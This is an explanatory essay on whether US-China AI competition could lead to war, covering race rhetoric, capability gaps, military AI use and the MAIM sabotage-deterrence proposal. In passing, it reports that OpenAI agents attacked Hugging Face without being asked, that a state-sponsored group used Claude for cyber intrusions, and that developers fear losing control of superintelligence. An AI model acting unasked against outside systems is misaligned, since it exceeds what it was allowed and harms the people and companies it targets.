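# Is the AI race a road to war? Military threat, attacks on data centres and the case for economic rivalry

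## What "AI race" and "AI war" mean

An AI race is competition between states or firms to build or adopt more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The main competitors today are the United States and China, along with the private companies that build AI in each country. Politicians, executives and journalists often call this competition an "arms race" or an "AI war". Whether these military terms fit depends on whether the rivalry might one day lead states to kill people or is only commercial.

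People use "AI war" to mean three things. The first is the use of AI in war, for instance to steer drones or pick out targets in surveillance footage, which armed forces would do even if no countries were competing to build the best systems. The second is a war over AI, in which a state might bomb a rival's data centre to stop work on a more powerful model. The third is economic competition, which people call a war for effect, as in "price war". Evidence for one of these is poor evidence for the others. The use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine is weak evidence about whether the United States and China would fight over who builds the better model, and a Chinese chatbot can take customers from an American one without any violence.

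People still switch between these meanings. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Wang had also warned a House Armed Services subcommittee that the country that best integrates new technology "into war-fighting wins", by which he meant actual fighting. By contrast, Fortune (2026) used "AI war" in the web address of an article about chatbot ratings.

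### The technology and the buildings it needs

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusting the weights a little at a time to correct its errors. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Many of the companies that build them say they are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Some aim beyond AGI for superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Neither term has an agreed test, so people arguing about who is closer to AGI may have different systems in mind.

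Training takes compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, with its own cooling and a high-capacity connection to the power grid. Frontier training is concentrated in a few very large data centres because tens of thousands of chips must work together. Each chip handles a share of a calculation, and the chips must exchange results before any of them can start the next step. One slow connection leaves the rest idle, so developers pack the chips close together and join them with short, fast links. Such a cluster can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, and its substations and cooling plant are visible on commercial satellite images. It also costs billions of dollars, which few organisations can raise.

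A military planner could therefore find the places where a rival trains its best models, but destroying a model would be harder. Developers can spread a training run over several linked campuses, though this slows it somewhat. A finished model is a file that its owner can copy, and the copies can run in many smaller data centres at once, because running a model requires far less computing power in one place than training it does. So an attack could delay the rival's next model but would probably not eliminate its latest one.

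### Terms from military strategy

In an arms race, rivals build up military forces in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, gives the example of Britain and its European competitors in the late nineteenth century, when each built warships to match or outdo the others. He points out that anyone could see who led by counting the ships. Nobody has an equivalent count for AI, and Lewis argues that there are so many statistics to choose from that a careful selection can support any story.

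Deterrence means preventing an action by making its expected loss exceed its expected gain. If an attack has a probability *p* of winning something worth *G* to the attacker, and an expected loss of *L*, deterrence holds as long as the attacker believes that *L* is greater than *p* × *G*. For example, NATO promises that an attack on Estonia would mean war with the whole alliance. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is when each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. American and Soviet missile submarines helped maintain it during the Cold War, since neither side could expect to find and sink all the other's boats in a surprise attack.

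A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor still under construction, when Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was not about to have one. A pre-emptive attack targets a rival that seems about to strike. The usual example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border, although historians dispute whether Egypt meant to attack. Bombing a data centre during a training run would nearly always be preventive, because an unfinished model poses no threat yet. It would also be a kinetic attack, which destroys things physically with missiles, bombs or drones, unlike a cyberattack or covert sabotage, which might do damage without an explosion.

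Escalation is the growth of a conflict in violence or extent as each side responds to the other. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and within a week Russia, Germany, France and Britain were also at war. Anyone who proposes a small, deniable act of sabotage against an AI project has to explain why the victim's response would also stay small.

### How the race language spread

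Much of the vocabulary dates from 2017. That July, China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan was mostly industrial but also called for military uses. In September, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. American defence circles noticed the Chinese plan at once. According to Transformer, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS soon described, in a sponsored magazine article, a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

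In a presidential debate in late 2019, the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang said that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China". Pascal and Hwang (2019) replied within weeks in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*. They wrote that machine learning is a toolbox with uses ranging from recognising objects in pictures to composing symphonies, and that it is far from clear what "winning" would mean. They also expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to military equipment for the foreseeable future. That forecast predates the generation of systems that followed ChatGPT and deserves less trust now, but their question about what winning would mean has held up better.

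One answer to it gained support in Washington over the next few years. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, some officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. On this view, the race would end when someone built AGI, and the winner would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let one state impose its will on its rivals without unacceptable losses.

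The Trump administration kept the word "race" but changed much of its meaning. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* likens this to the Cold War's space race and nuclear build-up, a contest with one finish line and one victor. Yet David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI official, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". They describe a contest over diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military after its invention. This contest has no finish line, and both countries can do well in it. "Winning the AI race" may therefore mean building a machine that settles the balance of power, or selling more chips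 and software than the competition. Companies that sell chips and software have done much to spread the phrase.

### How close the two countries stand

Most talk of an AI race assumes that someone knows who is ahead and by how much. The newest scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that rates models on a wide range of tests. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, 18 more than the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Five weeks earlier the gap had been 3 points, with the same Kimi model at 55 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

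In the meantime, Anthropic released a stronger model, and Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models do less well, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. Kimi itself did not get worse. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), from early December, puts the gap to the top models at 11 or 12 points. The United States leads on all of these figures, but the size of its lead on this index is unsettled.

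The gap is easier to interpret when measured in time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index and estimates how long ago American models reached the scores Chinese models have now. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored 145.3, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released five months earlier. The margin of error on the Alibaba score runs from about 140 to 153, so any single comparison is weak evidence. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen, and every model at the frontier was American.

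The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own report had put the model roughly level with American models of the time. CAISI also concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that Artificial Analysis showed the gap holding steady at the time, and added that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

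Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". It bases this partly on Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, which measures only which answers they prefer. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one there by 39 points, which Fortune gave as 2.7%. The percentage means very little, because Arena's scale has no natural zero. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead implies that voters prefer the American model with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 times in 100, which is close to even.

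In October Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3% on LiveBench, a set of tests with fixed answers, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The gap in hacking was much wider. In a joint British and American study, Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship in July, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The hacking result matters more than the votes on Arena for judging the risk of war.

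Press reports often confuse the gap between countries with the gap between open and closed models. Anyone can download and run an open model, because its developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI found that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. These figures do not measure the gap between countries, because the American company OpenAI has published an open model and the Chinese company Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max closed. The two gaps look alike because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware, for example, presented Barry's hacking figure as a general difference in intelligence between a Chinese model and an American one.

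The American lead in general capability is probably still several months but less than a year, wider in hacking and narrower in everyday use. News coverage swings much more than the lead does. When Kimi K3 came out in July and beat American rivals in a coding test, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By September the model had slipped from third to ninth in the world, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A steady lead doesn't seem to reassure anyone either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer.

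### Where the three positions part

Some officials, researchers and executives believe that AI will decide military power, and that a country facing a dangerous rival therefore has to win the race. Others fear the race itself. Schmidt, Wang and Dan Hendrycks, for example, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a bid for dominance in AI would invite sabotage by rivals. The worst case is an exchange of attacks on data centres between nuclear powers. A third group, including Lewis, Pascal and Hwang, sees mostly economic competition and thinks the language of war misdescribes it. Some who share that view add that such language makes the competition more dangerous. Much of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether a lead in AI, perhaps of only a few months, would give a state decisive military power before its rivals caught up, and whether any government would risk war with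 a nuclear power to stop a training run. The camps also disagree about whether Washington and Beijing are sprinting towards AGI or making a long effort to spread useful software through their economies. Even people who agree that the military danger is real disagree about whether racing reduces it.

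## The case that military danger requires winning the race

The argument for racing has four premises: AI will transform military power; an early lead will grow, because AI speeds up AI research; a hostile state with such a lead would use it against others; and if one side holds back, the other will not. The conclusion is that a country with a hostile rival must get ahead and stay ahead. Not everyone who accepts this conclusion relies on all four premises. Some are thinking of software that armed forces already use, and others of a superintelligence that nobody has built.

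### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired in 2024, gave the argument its present form. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He made the military case in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He attributes this to a 20- to 30-year lead in technologies such as guided munitions, sensors and early stealth aircraft.

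He expects AI to open a gap of that size much faster. Once AI can do the work of AI researchers, a developer can run many copies of it to build better AI. Superintelligence would follow about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would then make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At ten times the historical pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is the Gulf War gap. The average American lead over China from 2023 to 2025 was seven months, which would equal almost six years. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be decisive if one side had human-level AI and the other had something far more capable.

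The calculation depends on how much automated researchers speed up progress. If they speed it up by only half, seven months yield less than eleven months of progress at the earlier pace, and the comparison with Iraq fails. Aschenbrenner also believes that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, for instance by locating submarines that are undetectable today, but this is conjecture about technology that does not exist yet.

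Aschenbrenner cites the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threat to Taiwan as evidence of what China might do with such a lead. A dictator with superintelligence could also replace soldiers and police officers, who might rebel, with obedient machines, so the regime might never fall. Aschenbrenner admits that he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, but he thinks the consequences of misplaced trust would be too serious to take the chance.

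Aschenbrenner dismisses the hope of a treaty limiting AI by comparing it to total nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, enough to preserve mutual assured destruction even if the other cheated. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because a country that cheated could gain military superiority over all the others with a crash programme. He thinks limits on AI would be unstable in the same way, since a few months of secret work might be decisive. This objection is much weaker if AI research does not accelerate sharply.

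He also thinks racing is safer. Developers might need to pause for six months at a critical moment to make sure they can control a new system. A country two years ahead could pause and still be ahead, but a country two months ahead would probably press on out of fear. Once its victory was certain, the United States could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the most dangerous weapons.

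Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in people believing that AGI is near. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked the forecasts against events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to guard AI as a national security secret, but it loosened export controls.

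### Wang, the White House and the Pentagon

In the letter behind his "AI war" advertisement, which Scale AI published, Alexandr Wang writes mostly about the economy and public administration. He describes "a new kind of technological arms race" and claims that China's government spends about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. He proposes more federal spending, a task force on the workforce, better organised government data, cheaper energy and light regulation backed by testing. He mentions defence several times but never AGI or superintelligence. He also complains that Washington neglects data, which he says accounts for about 30% of leading technology companies' AI investment. Scale AI sold data for training models, so it stood to gain if the government took his advice.

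The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap both economic and military benefits. It calls on the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and on officials to enforce chip export controls more strictly. This version of the case doesn't depend on a sudden leap to superintelligence, because a country that sells most of the world's AI has more money, engineers and computing power for its armed forces to draw on.

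The Pentagon went further on speed. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". In the strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), he writes that AI will redefine military affairs over the next decade and that this change "is a race". Emil Michael, the department's head of research, says in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* that "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any rule not required by statute, and officials must weigh risks "as if we were at war". His seven priority projects include new ways of fighting with AI, AI agents that help manage battles, and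 access to leading models for three million staff.

Hegseth also tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he estimates neither risk. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system does what the people responsible for it intend. The unclassified memorandum does not mention AGI, and it refers to "adversaries" without naming China. Hegseth wants a lead in adoption, and he calls cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables". He claims that forces that use AI sooner also learn sooner how to fight with it, which is a far more modest kind of compounding than machines designing their own successors.

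Some people in the military do make the AGI argument. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" to help the free world win the race to AGI and survive the result.

### Amodei's case for a lead, and for slowing down

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants the United States to stay ahead mainly by denying China chips. He and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. Weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed.

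Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, replied that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still need millions of chips, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, he expected a "bipolar" world in which both it and the United States had such systems. China might then pull ahead, even from an equal start, because it could direct more of its talent and industry towards military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have these systems, at least for a while. They might then use AI to build better AI and so keep their lead. Amodei conceded that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but thought they would struggle to hide a hundred billion dollars' worth. He said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's medical and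 scientific benefits.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has repeated the argument since. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it warned that authoritarian countries might use AI "to establish global military dominance". Chhabra (2025), testifying before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that American military leadership may depend on winning "the AI frontier". In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic hoped that democracies would secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a neck-and-neck race. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so export controls would help its business as well as the national interest Amodei describes.

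In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons. AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He wants companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, then agree on limits within the democracies, and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, but he does not want them to stop training models. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

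Amodei still thinks the United States must stay ahead. In the same essay he asks Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. He wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he would also bar sales of chip-making equipment and limit China's remote use of data centres abroad. If controls hold China back enough, American companies can slow down and still stay in front. So he no longer thinks that staying ahead requires the United States to go as fast as it can. In 2025 he argued for a lead partly because AI can speed up its own development, and this has since become one of his main reasons for caution.

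ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. They save effort by copying methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, there would be less to copy, so China would probably slow down too. These are one analyst's estimates, and they come with many caveats.

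Neither government welcomed Amodei's plan. Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's refusal is weak evidence that it would also reject a more balanced offer of mutual restraint, because Amodei was asking it to accept a slowdown and lose its access to chips at the same time.

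Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that Amodei has not explained how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, or why it would outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics.

### What armed forces already do with AI

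The best evidence that AI matters to military power comes from current wars. The leading American example in intelligence analysis is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine satellite images, surveillance feeds and other classified data. According to Mail.ru's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post article, the Pentagon began adding Claude to Maven in late 2024 and used the model to summarise field intelligence reports, track logistics and identify possible targets.

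Target identification became the main use when the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) cites unnamed people interviewed by the Post, who said that Maven and Claude proposed hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian's report that Maven also recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

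Officials have confirmed much less. The Pentagon did not immediately answer the Post's questions, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. In June the US government said that its forces had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in the strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, in *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), attributed the statement to a senior Pentagon official. The detailed account of Claude's role still comes from press reports. Many of these, including Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), repeat the same Post article and so add little evidence. The Wall Street Journal had reported the use of Claude before the Post did.

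Faster targeting can also produce mistakes more quickly. A missile hit a school in southern Iran on the first day and killed 165 people, according to Iranian state media, a figure nobody had independently verified at the time. Early reports did not establish whether software had put the school on a target list. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian drone developer said the strike showed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the Post that AI lets the military prepare targets "at machine speed", and that people must check its work because it makes errors.

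The Iran case also shows how much the Pentagon values commercial models. Hours before the bombing began, Trump banned Anthropic from government work because the company would not lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth's strategy requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Yet the military kept using Claude, and one of the Post's sources said the government would compel Anthropic to supply it if necessary. But if Grok did the same work, having the best model may have mattered less than having Maven and the data that feed it.

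Drones use simpler AI. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers on their airfields. The SBU later said that some drones lost their signal and switched to AI to follow a planned route. The SBU is a party to the war reporting its own success, but the function it described is limited and plausible. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the flight alone is harder to stop.

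The best-documented cyber case dates from November 2025, when the American company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude also invented some of its findings. Ten months later, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*, Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces. Both disclosures come from the company that makes the model, so outsiders could check little of the detail. They support the claim that AI is useful to hostile states, but they also show that a country that leads in AI can still supply it to its rivals unless its companies control who uses their models.

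### Which premises depend on AGI

These cases show that existing AI can shorten the search for targets, keep a drone on course and do much of a hacker's routine work. Iran was a much weaker opponent, and the United States could have bombed it heavily without AI, so the war is no evidence of how a contest would go between two powers with similar systems, one a few months ahead of the other. It is also no evidence that AI research will accelerate enough to turn a lead of months into one of decades. That claim depends on AGI, or at least on AI that can replace most AI researchers.

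The other premises depend on the kind of AI. China's government may be hostile in either case, but an army with better targeting software can do far less harm than one that can disarm its enemies. If rivals refuse to limit today's military AI, a country that falls behind loses some effectiveness but can usually recover, as with most weapons. A short delay threatens permanent defeat only if the leader's advantage compounds.

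The evidence from current wars therefore supports the view that a country with dangerous rivals should adopt useful military AI and learn to defend against it, but it does not show that the country must reach AGI first. Hegseth's claim that delay is riskier than imperfect alignment would be easier to defend if a delay of a few months could be decisive, but he does not argue that it could.

Aschenbrenner argues that the military danger requires winning the race, but he accepts that the race also gives rivals a reason to attack. If the first country to build superintelligence will soon be too powerful to challenge, its rivals have only a short time to stop it. He expects them to consider disabling its computing clusters in that time, and he warns that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous".

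## The case that an AI race could provoke attacks on data centres

Aschenbrenner's fear of first strikes is an example of a problem that political scientists described long before anyone tried to build superintelligence. A state that expects to be much weaker in a few years may prefer to fight now, even if its rival has done nothing hostile. A country close to superintelligence might therefore frighten its rivals into attacking the data centres where it trains its models, without any government wanting a war.

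### The commitment problem

In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee the outcome would do better to agree on it in advance. Fearon thought two obstacles to such a bargain were especially important. The first is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff. The second, which he called a commitment problem, is that sometimes an agreement both sides prefer to war cannot last, because one of them will later have good reason to break it.

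Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 10 in the fighting whether it won or not. War is therefore worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each state, and both gain from any peaceful division that gives each of them more than 40. Now suppose that in two years one state will have a 95% chance of winning. War will then be worth 95 − 10 = 85 to that state, so it will accept no less in a settlement. Its rival can expect at most 15 if it waits, but 40 if it fights today.

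The rising state would willingly promise its rival 45 forever, because the remaining 55 is more than it would get from a war now. But in two years it could break the agreement and demand 85. Both sides know this, so the declining state can't rely on the promise and attacks. Fearon argues that it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. The problem remains even if the rising state's leaders are sincere, because they or their successors will decide whether to keep the promise after the balance of power has changed, and no court can compel them.

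A small shift in power is much less dangerous. If the rising state's chances went from 50% to only 55%, its rival would lose at most 5 by waiting, and a modest concession today could make up for that. In the first example the loss is at least 25, and the rising state may have nothing to offer now that would make up for it. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued more generally in 2006 that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount compared with what the two sides save by not fighting. The usual historical example is Germany in 1914. Its generals expected Russia to complete its rearmament and its western railways by about 1917, and some preferred a war before then, though historians disagree about how much this influenced the decision to go to war.

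Fearon also explained why states struggle to secure peace by giving up something that is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded islands and border territory from Finland. Losing the land would have done Finland far less harm than a war, but the Finns refused because they feared that giving it up would make the next Soviet demand harder to resist. Similarly, a government that gives up access to AI chips in return for a promise of good treatment also gives up part of its means of enforcing that promise. Under Amodei's proposal, China would have to make roughly this trade.

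AI fits Fearon's model only if the first country to reach some level of AI gains a great deal of power, too quickly for others to catch up or negotiate, and if an attack could prevent this or delay it long enough to matter. If AI instead strengthens countries over decades, as electricity did, a rival never reaches a point where it must attack or submit. Aschenbrenner uses largely the same assumptions to argue for racing. The more decisive a lead would be, the more reason countries have to seek it, and to stop a rival that is about to get it.

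On these assumptions, China has the stronger motive to attack today, because the United States is ahead. American debate tends to start from the opposite case, in which China gets ahead and Washington must decide what to do.

### From espionage to missiles

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published in March 2025, applies this reasoning to AI in detail. It appeared about six weeks after Wang's advertisement urging Trump to win the "AI war". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and has advised xAI and Scale AI. All three want the United States to compete, for example by making more of its own chips and putting AI into its armed forces, but they object to a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

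In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that the plan would work only if China did not try to stop it. The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the American public, but not from Soviet spies. A superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites can see, and staff whom foreign intelligence services could watch or recruit.

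A rival would have two reasons to fear such a project. If it succeeded, its owner could use AI to do AI research, pull far ahead and perhaps find a way around other countries' nuclear deterrents. If its developers lost control of the system, the result could be a catastrophe for every country. The second fear does not depend on the commitment problem. Even a trusted government could not reassure its rivals by promising to behave well, because the danger would come from its mistakes.

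A frightened state could then respond in steps, which the authors compare to the rungs of a ladder:

1. Espionage, to learn how far the project has got and what it is for.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades the work without revealing who did it, or even that anyone did.
3. Open cyberattack on the data centre or on the systems that keep it running.
4. Kinetic attack on the data centre or its power supply.
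5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower rungs of the escalation ladder are cheaper and easier to deny. The authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary, because AI training is delicate, involves a lot of equipment and many people, and often goes wrong even without sabotage. They include the higher rungs because a state that believed its survival was at stake might not stop if the lower ones failed.

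"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a condition called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to make the bid. The hoped-for result is a stalemate in which countries keep developing and using AI but none dares to rush to build superintelligence. That would postpone superintelligence and give everyone more time to learn how to control it.

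Under MAIM, the leading state does not have to promise its rivals that it will be generous once it is dominant, a promise Fearon thought worthless, because they can stop it from becoming dominant. This works only if they can attack its AI projects for as long as those projects could threaten them.

### Why the authors think MAIM already exists

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney distinguishes two claims in the original paper, that MAIM describes the present and that it is a goal to pursue. The description could be accurate and MAIM still be a bad goal if states would sabotage each other's projects and this led to war. MAIM could also be a sensible goal even if no such deterrence exists yet.

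*Superintelligence Strategy* bases the description on how vulnerable AI developers are now. The large powers already have spies, hackers and missiles. Most AI companies guard their secrets like ordinary businesses, and their largest data centres stand above ground and depend on outside power. Protecting them against a determined state would take years, and rivals could watch the work being done. On this view, MAIM requires no agreement between governments, only that they recognise they can already wreck each other's projects.

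The text quoted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* describes the world as "already approaching" a situation like nuclear MAD, which is a weaker claim than saying it is already in one. The text also says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects", while another version of the paper says that they "may threaten to sabotage" them. A successful threat leaves the data centre undamaged, whereas preventive sabotage damages it and risks retaliation. The argument depends on both, since nobody will believe the threat unless sabotage is possible, but only the threat is deterrence in the ordinary sense.

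The paper shows that rivals have the means to attack data centres and, on its assumptions, a motive. This does not establish that they would notice a bid for AI dominance in time and dare to act, and critics have strongly challenged the paper on this point.

### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as only potentially stable and proposes several ways to make it safer, most of them adapted from Cold War ideas.

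They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to one another. A state that finds an intruder in its data centre should be able to tell that the aim is to stop a particular project, not to prepare for a general attack. Both sides should also know in advance which AI projects would provoke a response, because a developer that provokes one by accident is in as much danger as one that does so on purpose.

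They also want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyberattack, so that a frightened government could try that before using missiles. This is the least comfortable of the proposals because it asks rivals to prepare attacks on each other for the sake of stability. A country could also use the same skills and access to hold others back while it raced ahead.

Another proposal is to build large data centres far from cities. The United States put many of its nuclear missiles in thinly populated states such as Montana and North Dakota, which kept the most likely targets away from large populations. Remote data centres would likewise reduce the number of people an attack might kill. They would also make an attack easier to contemplate. MAIM depends on this to some extent, because rivals might doubt that anyone would attack a data centre if it meant killing thousands of civilians.

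Finally, the authors want transparency about what data centres are doing. Most data centres train or run models for ordinary purposes, such as medical research or answering customers' questions, and a state that could not tell these from a bid for superintelligence might attack the wrong one. The authors suggest inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a project complies with agreed limits, to protect its secrets. A state would have a reason to accept inspections, since its rival would otherwise rely on guesswork and spies. Inspections would address private information, the other obstacle in Fearon's paper, even if the commitment problem remained.

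The paper also calls for controls that keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states. Two governments can learn to read each other's signals more easily than ten can, and a group with no cities or data centres of its own has little to lose from sabotage.

### How far MAIM resembles MAD

MAIM partly resembles mutual assured destruction, as its name suggests. In both, the two sides stay cautious because neither can protect itself, and neither arrangement requires trust or friendship. A good defence can also be dangerous in both. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles, partly because a country that felt safe behind its defences might be more willing to strike first. A data centre that no rival could reach would weaken MAIM in the same way, and rivals might attack it while it was still under construction.

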